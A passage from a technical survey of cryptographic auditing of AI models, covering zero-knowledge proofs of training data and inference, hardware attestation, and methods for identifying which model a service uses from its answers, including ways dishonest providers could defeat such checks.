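where $x_{ij}$ is the feature's value in record $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is the model's prediction minus the label, and $s_i$ is 1 if the record is in the current batch and 0 if not. The sum runs over all the committed records, which hides the batch but makes a proof for a small batch as slow as one for the whole dataset.

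The trainer commits to the columns $s$ and $\varepsilon$ and proves the sum with a sumcheck, a protocol that halves the table in each round. Suppose there are two records, both in the batch, with feature values 3 and 4 and labels 4 and 9. With a weight of 2, the predictions are 6 and 8, the errors are 2 and −1, and the gradient is $2 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 4 = 2$. The trainer draws a straight line through the two values in each column. The error becomes $2 - 3X$, the feature $3 + X$, and $s$ stays at 1. It sends their product,

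$$p(X) = (2 - 3X)(3 + X) = 6 - 7X - 3X^2.$$

The auditor checks that $p(0) + p(1) = 6 - 4 = 2$ and picks a random $X$, say 5, where $p(5) = -104$. The trainer then has to open its column commitments at the same point. The error line gives −13 and the feature line gives 8, and their product is −104, as required. A trainer that claimed a gradient of 3 would have to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree three or less agree in at most three points, so a random $X$ from a large field would almost certainly expose the false claim.

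With 256 records this takes eight rounds, and the random values come from Fiat–Shamir. The trainer also adds a random column that sums to zero to keep the polynomials from leaking anything about the data.

The trainer chose the error column, so the auditor must also check that it matches the predictions and labels. At $X = 5$, the weight times the feature gives 16, and the line through the labels gives $4 + 5 \cdot 5 = 29$, so the error of $16 - 29 = -13$ is correct. Sharma found that the verifier for linear regression had originally left this check out, so a trainer could have used any errors.

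The column $s$ has a similar hole, because the thesis's verification procedure doesn't force its values to be 0 or 1. In the example, a trainer that commits to 4 instead of the first 1 gets a gradient of $4 \cdot 6 - 4 = 20$, and every check still passes. With 23 features and a constant term, 24 suitable records would let a trainer reach any weights it wants in a single step, including those of a model it had trained on stolen data. The auditor could prevent this by requiring proofs that $s_i(s_i - 1) = 0$ for every record and that the column adds up to the batch size. A dishonest trainer could still choose its batches to influence the weights, unless public randomness determines them, as in ZKAudit.

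Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability with the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Circuits cannot compute it directly, so the thesis uses $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{x}{4} - \frac{x^3}{48}$ and gives the error as under 0.03 for $x$ between −5 and 5. The error is that small only for $x$ between about −1.8 and 1.8. At $x = 5$ the formula gives −0.85, while the sigmoid gives 0.99. The proof would show that the trainer followed the formula, but following it would train the model in the wrong direction for customers with high scores.

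### Two commitments to the same data

The gradient proof uses the column commitments and the list check uses the row commitments, but nothing ensures that both commit to the same data. A trainer could commit to the columns of a stolen dataset and the rows of a harmless one. Both checks would pass, and the auditor would certify a model trained entirely on stolen records. Sharma's soundness theorem assumes that the two commitments agree, and the thesis describes this gap as its most important open problem.

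The thesis proposes opening both kinds of commitment at one shared random entry of the table. If "entry" means an actual cell, this check is too weak, because a trainer that swapped ten of 256 records would escape detection about 25 times out of 26. The shared point has to lie outside the table, as $X = 5$ did.

The existing commitments seem to allow such a check without a new proof system. If the random $X$ is 5, the line through the feature values 3 and 4 gives $-4 \cdot 3 + 5 \cdot 4 = 8$. The auditor can combine the published row commitments as $-4C_1 + 5C_2$ to get a commitment to a polynomial whose value at that feature's position should be 8. If the trainer opens this combined commitment for every feature and the label, and all the values match the column openings, the rows and columns almost certainly agree. $X$ must depend on the row commitments, so that the trainer cannot adjust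 them afterwards. The public parameters must also stop at degree $d$. Otherwise a trainer could add a term that is zero at all the positions $0$ to $d$, which leaves the record unchanged but moves its point off the bank's list.

### What the prototype measured

Sharma tested the protocol on a public dataset from the UCI repository. The dataset has 23 features for each of 30,000 credit-card customers of a Taiwanese bank in 2005. The gradient proofs used at most 256 records, the limit of the prototype's setup.

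| | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, linear regression, 256 records | about 80 KB | 2.9 seconds | 475 ms |
| One step, logistic regression, 256 records | a few KB more | 3.1 seconds | 497 ms |
| List check for one record | about 20 KB | under 1.5 ms | about 4.5 ms |

Elsewhere, the thesis also gives 3.7 and 7.9 ms for the list check. Proofs of absence take longer than proofs of presence. A full audit used 4,096 training records, between 5% and 100% of which came from the bank, and the auditor identified every one correctly. The test included no cheating, so it shows only that honest proofs pass.

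The prototype also does not achieve the security that the thesis proves. It does its arithmetic in a field of about $2^{61}$ elements, while the proof assumes one of about $2^{255}$. A cheating trainer can keep changing its polynomials until the hash yields an $X$ that lets a false proof pass. In the small field this would take about $2^{59}$ attempts, which is feasible for a determined attacker. The prototype also generates its secret setup values from fixed text strings, so anyone who reads the code can compute them and forge openings.

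Sharma estimates that proving all 30,000 records would take about six minutes per training step, or ten hours for 100 steps, and that the proofs for those 100 steps would total roughly 16 MB. The list checks, at 20 KB per record, would add another 600 MB regardless of the number of training steps.

The auditor sees which row numbers are on the bank's list. To show the auditor only how many records match, the bank would have to prove the total without revealing the answer for each record.

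### Licences in the leaves and hidden batches

One commitment can serve both purposes if the circuit that trains on a record also checks where the record came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for language models. Each leaf of a Merkle tree is a hash of a training example, its source, its licence, the version of the code that prepared it and a policy tag. For each training step, the trainer proves that the examples used are in the tree with the published root and that training on them produces the new weights.

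The system uses LoRA to keep the circuits small. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices beside each large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The trainer can draw its batches in public or in private. In public mode, the batches follow from a published seed, so anyone can recompute which examples the trainer used. In private mode, the circuit draws the batches and proves that the examples are in the tree without revealing them or their positions. The trainer can still prove that it respected a quota, such as a limit on medical examples in each pass through the data. But outsiders can't recompute the selection, and the trainer could try many secret seeds until one produced batches it liked. Akgül and colleagues suggest mixing the modes, such as by making every tenth pass public.

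The trainer writes the licence in each leaf, so a trainer can mark a stolen record as freely licensed and all the proofs will still pass. To prevent this, the system would need the rights holder's signature on each licence, or a check against a secret list held by the rights holder, like the bank's.

Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step for ranks 8 and 16, and a final proof of 4 to 6 MB that takes less than 200 ms to verify. Their larger mixture has 200,000 examples, so one pass in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps. Proving those steps one after another would take 15 to 27 hours. The approximations needed for the proofs raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

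Private mode hides the examples but not which dataset was used, because the tree's root is public. Hiding the dataset among others in a registry would require the same changes as the proofs of inference described earlier. The digest of the starting model and the training settings are also public and could identify the developer.

### What larger models cost

Proving the training of a full neural network takes much more computation. According to Sharma, Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights and a batch of 16 images. It combines the proofs of the steps as it goes, so the final proof takes 130 ms to verify however long the training lasted.

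*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds per step to prove LoRA training for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving 3,125 steps would take nine days. The paper also cites an estimate that proving the training of the largest models with existing methods would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself.

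Their June 2026 paper proposes a way round this for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Nobody has built the system. The trainer would publish a commitment to its dataset, starting weights and architecture, then hash its intermediate results while it trains. The auditor would install devices on the network cables to hash the traffic between machines. Later, the auditor would pick steps at random, and the trainer would rerun only those and prove that the results match both sets of hashes. The proof would check the same floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs perform, whereas earlier systems prove a whole-number approximation.

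Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-weight model, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run, not counting the proofs. Most of the added cost comes from making the GPUs give exactly the same result each time, which slowed a seven-billion-weight model by 1.6% to 8.2%. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list thirteen open problems. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, or the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training.

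Random checks are also better at catching widespread cheating than at catching the use of a few stolen records. If the auditor checks 300 random steps out of a million, a trainer that cheats in 1% of all steps has a 95% chance of being caught. If the trainer uses the bank's customer records in only ten steps, the chance is 0.3%.

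## DeepProve: showing that the model in use is the listed one

A developer can get a model listed honestly, prove membership every month and still answer the hospital's questions with a different model, because the membership proof doesn't involve the server that answers them. Switching also saves money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the usual ways: using a smaller model when traffic is heavy, rounding weights more coarsely, skipping layers, shortening the conversation history, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Customers will rarely notice these changes from the answers if the provider makes them only occasionally. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkComposer* that the properties an auditor certified for one model no longer hold once another replaces it.

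A proof of inference closes this gap, provided that it concerns the same commitment as the membership proof.

### One commitment for two proofs

Suppose each registry entry is a hash of a commitment $com$ to the model's weights $W$, the developer's public key $pk$ and a salt $s$. For each customer the developer makes a fresh commitment $C$ to the same weights. It proves once that

$$\mathrm{Path}\big(H(com \,\|\, pk \,\|\, s),\, \pi\big) = R \;\wedge\; com = \mathrm{Commit}(W;\rho) \;\wedge\; C = \mathrm{Commit}(W; r),$$

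and with every answer that

$$C = \mathrm{Commit}(W; r) \;\wedge\; y = F(W, x, t).$$

Here $F$ is the exact calculation the model performs, $x$ the input, $y$ the answer and $t$ the seed for any random choices. The root $R$, the commitment $C$, $x$, $y$ and $t$ are public, and the rest is secret. The private key, the tag and the customer's request carry over from the earlier statement. Because $C$ is binding, the two proofs together show that the model in $C$ is on the list and that $y$ is that model's output on $x$.

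The hospital has to check that $C$ is the same in both proofs and stays the same for every answer under the contract. If it accepted a new $C$ each time, a developer with three listed models could answer from whichever was cheapest that day.

The seed $t$ needs similar care, because a developer that chose it on its own could generate fifty answers and keep the one it liked. *Sable* derives the seed from a random number that the customer sends.

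### From the finished answer back to the weights

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), published at the security conference CCS, describes a system that proves every token of a language model's answer. A model writes one token at a time and takes account of all the text so far at each step, so a circuit that repeated this process would have to go through the text again for every new token. With a 100-token prompt and a 500-token answer, that comes to 174,750 token positions. Ordinary software avoids the repetition by storing intermediate results in memory, but a circuit that did the same would have to prove that every value it read back was the right one, which also takes a lot of computation.

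DeepProve's prover generates the answer outside the circuit, then proves that the model produces that text. The circuit runs the model once over the prompt and answer together, scoring the possible next tokens at every position. If the prompt is "Dose?" and the answer is "take two tablets daily", with each word as one token, "take" must have the highest score after "Dose?", "two" must have the highest score after "take", and so on. One pass is enough because later tokens don't affect the scores at earlier positions in these models. In the longer example, the pass covers 599 positions, about 290 times fewer than running the model again for each new token.

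DeepProve builds the proof of that pass from lookup arguments and sumchecks, the protocol zkMLProv uses for gradients. Sanjaya and colleagues explain that such proofs run backwards through a model, starting with a claim about the final scores. For each layer, a sumcheck turns the claim about the layer's output into claims about its input and its weights, each at a random point. Lookup arguments handle steps other than addition and multiplication by using a table. For the common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, the table contains pairs such as (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the prover shows that each pair of input and output occurs in it.

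At the end, the customer can check the claim about the first layer's input, because it concerns only the text, which the customer has. The prover settles the remaining claims, which are about the weights, by opening its commitment at the random points. This step ties the answer to $C$, because a provider that had used other weights would almost certainly need a different value at those points.

Gailly and colleagues report proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer Google model. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At those speeds, proving a 500-token answer would take about 3 minutes with GPT-2 and about 6 minutes with Gemma 3. In the 2024 experiments by South and colleagues, the same answer would have taken 16 days with the much smaller nanoGPT.

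With several machines, DeepProve reaches 1,855 tokens a minute, or 16 seconds for the same answer. In their abstract, Gailly and colleagues don't name the model or the number of machines used for this figure. It would be an elevenfold gain if the model was GPT-2 and a 22-fold gain if it was Gemma 3. Sanjaya and colleagues divide such work by cutting GPT-2 into groups of layers, committing to the values passed between groups, and using the same commitment in the proofs on both sides of each cut. This made proving up to 4.83 times faster on one large machine, and up to 6.84 times faster when they also divided the input text. *NanoZK* (2026) also proves each layer separately, and a verifier can check the proofs for a 12-layer model in about 22 milliseconds.

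The abstract calls DeepProve's proofs zero-knowledge but does not state whether the weights stay hidden. It describes a customer who distrusts a cloud provider and already knows which model they asked for, so the weights don't need to be hidden from them. A developer with secret weights would have to confirm that the proofs mask every value they open.

The project's code page, *DeepProve*, describes proofs that cover the computation from the input tokens to choosing the highest-scoring next token. Chat services often choose at random among several likely tokens, and an answer produced that way would fail this check.

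### Proofs for much larger models

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026), by researchers from the company and several outside institutions, introduced FlashProve. The researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

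FlashProve reaches its speed by proving 24 requests together. That averages about 9 seconds per request, but a full batch takes about 3 minutes 40 seconds, and a customer may have to wait that long. Proving also uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows the text in the window. A provider could let a cheap model write the first 499 tokens of a 500-token answer, use the listed model for the last one, and still pass. An optional setting checks every token, though against a looser rule than "highest score". Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers measured no difference in speed, so a hospital has good reason to insist on this setting.

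*Sable*, published the same month, covers every token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops. On one GPU it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds. Because its proofs are not zero-knowledge, about 20,000 of them together would leak a provider's secret weights.

| | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to verify | Hides weights | Tokens checked |
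|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 s | Not stated in the abstract | All |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 s | Not stated in the abstract | All |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 110 | 17 to 21 s | Yes | One, or all by a looser rule |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 19 s | No | All, including random choices |

The company Attestable has announced speeds of 53 to 77 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company calls these alpha results and does not name its proof system.

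Both FlashProve and *Sable* prove an integer version of the model, because floating-point results can depend on the order in which numbers are added. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many requests they process together. Once such a difference changes one token, every later token can change too.

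A provider cannot serve the floating-point model and prove the integer one afterwards, because their replies rarely match throughout. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. *Sable* cites FlashProve's measurements, in which the integer and 16-bit models disagreed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. If mismatches were independent, a 64-token reply would match throughout only about one time in 90, even at the lower rate.

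*Sable* also measures what customers lose with the integer version. On standard text, its integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, scores on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'. These losses are modest, but an auditor cannot assume they will be as small on dosage questions. The developer should submit the integer version for the audit, since the hospital will receive that model's answers.

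### Hiding the entry in a proof of inference

A proof that hides a model's weights can still reveal which model is in use. In FlashProve, the provider publishes a single 6.5 MB commitment, and all customers check their proofs against it, so they can tell that they share a model. Making a fresh commitment for each customer would take 39 minutes of computation, which is practical, but the developer would then have to prove that each one contains the listed weights.

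With Pedersen-style commitments this is easy, because $C - com$ is a multiple of $H$ whenever both contain the same weights, and the developer can prove that it is one without using the weights. This shortcut doesn't work for FlashProve and *Sable*, which build their commitments from hashes. The developer instead makes a proof of inference against the listed commitment, keeps it secret, and proves in an outer circuit that it would pass verification and that its commitment belongs to an entry under $R$.

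The outer circuit has to repeat the verifier's work. For a 4,096-token proof, *Sable*'s verifier runs its hash function 4.2 million times. Proving the constraints for one run takes 2.8 microseconds, so proving all of them would take about 12 seconds. *Sable* contains the hash circuit, but the rest of the outer layer has not been built yet.

Neither method hides the architecture. FlashProve leaves it public, and Sanjaya and colleagues assume the customer knows it. As with the audit proofs, the model is therefore hidden only among listed models of the same design, unless the outer circuit can check several designs without revealing which one it used. Song also wants to hide the number and width of the layers, but leaves hiding a model among different architectures to future work. Statistical tests on the answers may also identify the model, whatever the proof conceals.

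### Checking a sample of the computation

A customer whose main worry is a provider saving money may not need a proof of every step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks a few random steps instead. The provider commits to all the calculation's intermediate values in a Merkle tree. The customer picks one output value at random, and the provider opens it together with the values and weights that feed into it. If the inputs are 3 and 4 and the weights are 2 and −1, the output should be $2 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 4 = 2$, so a provider that claimed 5 would fail. The customer then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check one layer further back, until the path reaches the prompt.

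Anchuri and colleagues follow a whole path because isolated checks at random places often missed a substituted model, whose inconsistencies appeared mainly in the late layers. In their tests on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, no model with very different behaviour passed the path check. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

The guarantee is weaker than a full proof's. It covers only a provider that runs a substantially different model, and it rests on experiments in which several ways of forging the intermediate values failed. No theorem rules out a better method. Checking more answers helps catch cheating that a single check often misses. If each check independently had a 10% chance of catching it, checking 50 answers would catch it 99.5% of the time.

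For a registry, the larger problem is that the provider reveals weights. Checking one value with 4,096 inputs reveals 4,096 of them. Anchuri and colleagues discuss adding zero knowledge. A path through the model uses only a tiny part of it, so a circuit for that path would be small. The same circuit could also check the path from the model's commitment to the registry's root.

Song's system already proves its samples in zero knowledge. The provider serves the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and records intermediate results. Afterwards it proves that randomly chosen blocks of the calculation lie within the rounding error allowed for that operation. The sample size follows from the share $\sigma$ of the computation that a cheat may get wrong. A provider can retry its proof until the hash selects blocks that suit it, and Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts with a total chance of success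 of at most $2^{-40}$:

$$2^{64}\,(1-\sigma)^k \le 2^{-40}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, this requires 104 samples. Song uses 105 for each of three kinds of check, or 315 in all. Lowering $\sigma$ to 0.1 raises the total to 2,073, and proving time rises roughly in proportion.

These thresholds suit a customer who wants the computing power it paid for. At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, in every answer. Even at 10%, almost 50 tokens of a 500-token answer could be false, and changing one token can turn 5 mg into 50 mg. Song states that the guarantee does not cover small changes to the output. The hospital would need a full proof, at least for the answers that matter most.

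The prototype is also slow so far, taking 450 seconds on a GPU to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights. Song has not yet completed the proof that the newest version is zero-knowledge.

An auditor that has the weights could check answers without a proof. In *TOPLOC*, the provider sends a fingerprint of its intermediate results, and the verifier reruns the model to check it. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 4 KB for a 500-token answer. The auditor could then tell the hospital that the answer came from a listed model without saying which one, but it would see every patient's question and learn who the developer's customers are.

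### Attestation by hardware

The protected processors that *Attestable Audits* uses for tests can also serve a model and sign a report containing a hash of the program. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes these features in current CPUs and some AI chips. In *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rate their computing overhead as low, compared with moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs.

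A report on the program alone does not identify the weights it loaded. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) mentions Tinfoil Modelwrap, a product that links the signed hash to a commitment to the weights. This identifies the running model exactly, so it also reveals which entry on the list is in use.

The developer could keep the report secret and prove in zero knowledge that the chip's signature is valid and that the digest in the report is on the list, much as zk-X509 does with certificates. A simpler design puts the membership check inside the protected program. The program loads the weights, hashes them, follows the path to $R$, and signs only the root, the question and the answer. Every developer would run the same published program, so its hash would not distinguish one model from another. The developer would need no zero-knowledge proof, but the program would have to support every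 listed architecture.

Song objects that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and software, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from its timing or power use. It also requires particular GPUs and excludes AI chips such as Google's TPUs. The risk is greater here than in ordinary cloud computing, because the party under suspicion may own the machine. *Beyond Training* includes deployers that subvert attestation among its adversaries and rates no mechanism as adequate against an adversary with a state's resources.

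Customers cannot impose any of these protections on their own. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, examined 50 defences for AI services and found that every cryptographic or hardware defence against a dishonest provider needs that provider's cooperation. A hospital has to ask for that cooperation before signing the contract.

### What counts as the same model

Zhou and colleagues define an honest service by its behaviour. Let $S$ be the service and $M^*$ the model the customer contracted for. For every input $x$ in the intended use, they require

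$$D\big(S(x),\, M^*(x)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two distributions of complete answers. They also require the bill to match the published prices. A digest draws the line elsewhere, because a harmless change of file format alters it and new instructions to the model do not.

In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) show how small a change to a model can be detected when its weights are public. They gave models three-token sequences, recorded the scores for every possible next token, and added up the differences between versions. Running the same model with different batch sizes gave a total of at most 10.9. A single fine-tuning step on one text gave at least 471, rounding the weights to 8 bits at least 3,499, and switching to another model of the same family at least 329,096.

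Llama models score about 128,000 possible tokens at each position, so a total difference of 471 over three positions averages about 0.001 per score. A difference that small would seldom change an answer. Such a test can show that two versions differ, but the auditor must still decide whether findings about one version apply to the other.

| Change | Effect on the digest of the weights | What a registry entry can cover |
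|---|---|---|
| Floating-point differences | None | Yes, if the entry fixes an integer version or an allowed rounding error |
| Quantisation | New digest | Each tested version, as its own entry |
| Fine-tuning | New digest, or a separate add-on file | Only the audited result |
| System prompt | None | Yes, if the entry includes a digest of the prompt |
| Tools and retrieved documents | None | The list of tools and their settings, but not what they return |

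Quantisation looks like the easiest change to cover with a proof, but the proof would not extend the auditor's guarantee to the quantised model. If the step size is 0.01, a weight of 0.512 becomes 51 steps, and a circuit can check that the difference of 0.002 is less than half a step. A developer could prove this for all its weights to show that its small model is a rounded copy of the listed one. But the guarantee concerned the original's error rate, and limiting how much each weight is rounded does not usefully limit the new error rate, so the auditor should test the rounded version too. If it lists both, a developer should count them as one model when working out its anonymity set, because 20 entries with two versions of each model hide a supplier among only ten.

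The case for a new audit is stronger after fine-tuning, because *Beyond Training* finds that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into a model. LoRA leaves the listed weights unchanged and stores the trained matrices in a separate file. If the circuit accepted those matrices as an extra secret input, the proof would pass whatever values they held. The commitment therefore has to contain every trained number that the calculation uses.

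A proof of inference can show almost nothing if it hides the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. If the prompt is in the secret part of the statement and nothing fixes its content, the developer could write an answer by hand, instruct the model to repeat it word for word, and truthfully prove that the listed model produced it. Song prevents this by including hidden prompts, number formats and the sampling rule in the public commitment that identifies the model. In a registry, the entry would contain a digest of the prompt, and the circuit would check that the input begins with that prompt. Hiding the reasoning that some models write before they answer is less dangerous, because the proof can check each reasoning token in the same way as the visible ones.

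The same trick works with retrieved documents. Zhou and colleagues place them, along with system prompts and tool results, in a layer of the service separate from the model, which passes instructions and outside text to the model as one sequence. A single digest cannot cover a search result that changes daily, and Song excludes the truth of tool results from the guarantee. The developer can make the retrieved text part of the public input $x$, so the hospital sees exactly what the model was given.

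When a developer updates its model, the new version needs a new entry and a new $C$, so the hospital learns the day of the change. If the auditor adds entries in quarterly batches, developers can all switch on one agreed date, and those whose model has not changed can also issue a fresh $C$ that day.

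## AdaptPrint: identifying a hidden model from its answers

A proof of inference can hide a model's weights and, with an outer circuit, its registry entry. But the hospital must still see the answer it is paying for, and answers differ between models, so they can help identify the model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found that models asked to name a smell in one word mostly say "lavender", but one that says "petrichor" tends to repeat it when asked again.

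Better cryptography would not help, because, as with ZKPROV, even a perfect proof leaves the answer in view.

### Six questions to a hidden model

*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) presents a method for identifying the model behind a service using only its answers to questions. Older methods send every service the same questions, for example about code. A medical assistant may refuse to answer these, and the developer's system prompt changes the answers it does give. In one test, a common filter rejected 133 of 144 questions from an older method, LLMmap, as off-topic, but only 3 of 54 from AdaptPrint. A developer would struggle to tell AdaptPrint's questions from ordinary use.

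The method works in rounds. Each begins with a question that another language model writes to suit the service. A request for a romantic poem could get a different answer every time, even from one model, while a question about a well-known fact would get much the same answer from all of them. The question therefore describes a situation in which the right choice isn't obvious. For a pet-care service, one question was about whether a cat that had started urinating on the laundry needed a vet that night. AdaptPrint then compares the hidden model with each candidate in three ways:

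1. The candidate answers the same question.
2. The candidate receives the opening of the hidden model's answer and continues it. AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the hidden model actually wrote next. It does this from three starting points and keeps the two best matches.
3. The hidden model and the candidate both answer a follow-up question about the hidden model's first answer, with that answer in front of them.

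In the second and third comparisons, the candidate works from the hidden model's own text, which is much longer than the question, so the unknown system prompt should have less effect.

Half of each score is for similar meaning and half is for shared wording. For the wording, let $G(x)$ be the set of short word sequences in answer $x$. The score is

$$J(x, y) = \frac{|G(x) \cap G(y)|}{|G(x) \cup G(y)|}.$$

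Two answers that each contain 100 sequences and share 40 of them score $40/160 = 0.25$. The method's guess is the candidate with the highest total.

Each round takes two answers from the hidden model and five from every candidate. Li and colleagues ran three rounds, so they needed six answers from the hidden model, and the queries cost about four cents per model identified.

### How often it is right

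Li and colleagues used 27 candidates and hid 12 of them, each from a different publisher, behind 18 system prompts for services such as medical diagnosis and event planning. Over the 216 combinations, AdaptPrint named the right model 80.6% of the time, and the right model was among its top five guesses 92.1% of the time. A single round was right 56% to 66% of the time, depending on the question. With only the 12 hidden models as candidates, accuracy after three rounds was 87.0%.

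The errors were concentrated in certain models. AdaptPrint recognised four models under all 18 prompts, but Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5 under fewer than ten. This model often writes long answers, which lower its wording score. If the hidden model's answer has 100 sequences and shares 40 with a candidate's, the score is 0.25 when the candidate's answer also has 100 sequences, but $40/460 \approx 0.09$ when it has 400. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the hidden model's total alone raised mimo-v2.5 to 13 out of 18, but cut accuracy across all the models to 32.4%.

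Fine-tuning doesn't reliably disguise a model. In 12 tests on two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, AdaptPrint identified the original Llama model eight times. AdaptPrint is less reliable when a service sends different questions to different models.

A membership proof makes this kind of identification easier. Normally a customer can't be sure that the hidden model is among the candidates, so Li and colleagues reject a guess when the top two scores are too close, which also discards some correct guesses. A valid proof removes that doubt by showing that the model is on the list. If the auditor publishes the names of the 20 listed models and the hospital can query them all, the hospital has a complete set of candidates. A listed model that is available only through its developer is harder to identify, because the hospital has nothing to compare it with and can only rule out the others.

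### Other tests on the answers

Parikh uses 40 one-word answers. A model's profile records how often it gave each answer to each question. For a new answer, let $n$ be the number of times the model gave it before, $N$ the number of recorded answers to that question, and $V$ the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. The model's score is the sum over all 40 answers of

$$\log \frac{n + 0.1}{N + 0.1V}.$$

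With $N = 8$ and $V = 10$, the value inside the logarithm is $6.1/9 \approx 0.68$ for a model that answered "petrichor" six times and $0.1/9 \approx 0.011$ for a model that never did. A single "petrichor" therefore favours the first model by a factor of 61. Among 94 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the method identified the right one 92.5% of the time. Adding a short system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

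Sampling settings also change the answers. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that lowering the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) from 1.0 to 0.8 shifted the answers about as much as switching to another model of the same family. Its method collects reference answers at several settings and takes four answers to each of 20 prompts.

The hospital may not need special questions. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier on ordinary answers. From one answer, it identified the right one of eight models from different families 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Accuracy fell to 55.9% after another model paraphrased the answers and a program stripped their formatting and punctuation.

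| | Answers from the hidden model | Candidates | Right model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6 | 27 | 80.6% |
| Parikh | 40, one word each | 94 | 92.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | 80 | 115 | 81.3%, or 89.9% with a trained classifier |
| Modarres and colleagues | 1 | 8 | 81.4% |

These figures are not directly comparable, since only the AdaptPrint test put long, realistic system prompts in front of the hidden models.

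Closely related models are harder to tell apart, which matters when a proof has already revealed the architecture. The classifier distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B correctly 66.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a hospital receives many answers, and if the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 of them would be right about 96% of the time.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's gradient, which describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly. They argue that the gradient preserves more information about the weights than the output does. Their method, ZeroPrint, sends a request to complete some code, then four versions with a few words replaced by near-synonyms. It turns the requests and answers into vectors and finds the matrix $J$ that best fits $\Delta y \approx J\,\Delta x$, where $\Delta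 x$ is the change in the request and $\Delta y$ the change in the answer. $J$ is the model's fingerprint. ZeroPrint uses two requests with five versions each, including the original, and sends each version 20 times, for a total of 200 queries.

ZeroPrint was tested on a different task, detecting whether one model derives from another. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 36.6% of related ones, compared with 63.4% for a method that reads the models' internal values. When Li and colleagues used ZeroPrint to pick one model out of 27, it was right 48.1% of the time.

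### Equality testing and its false alarms

A hospital with a particular model in mind could instead test whether the tool behaves like that model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from a service and from a reference copy of the model, and compute

$$\mathbb{E}[k(p, p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q, q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p, q)].$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are answers from the reference, $q$ and $q'$ are answers from the service, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the same source match at six positions, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only two. The statistic is then $6 + 6 - 4 = 8$. If both sources were the same model, the statistic would be close to zero.

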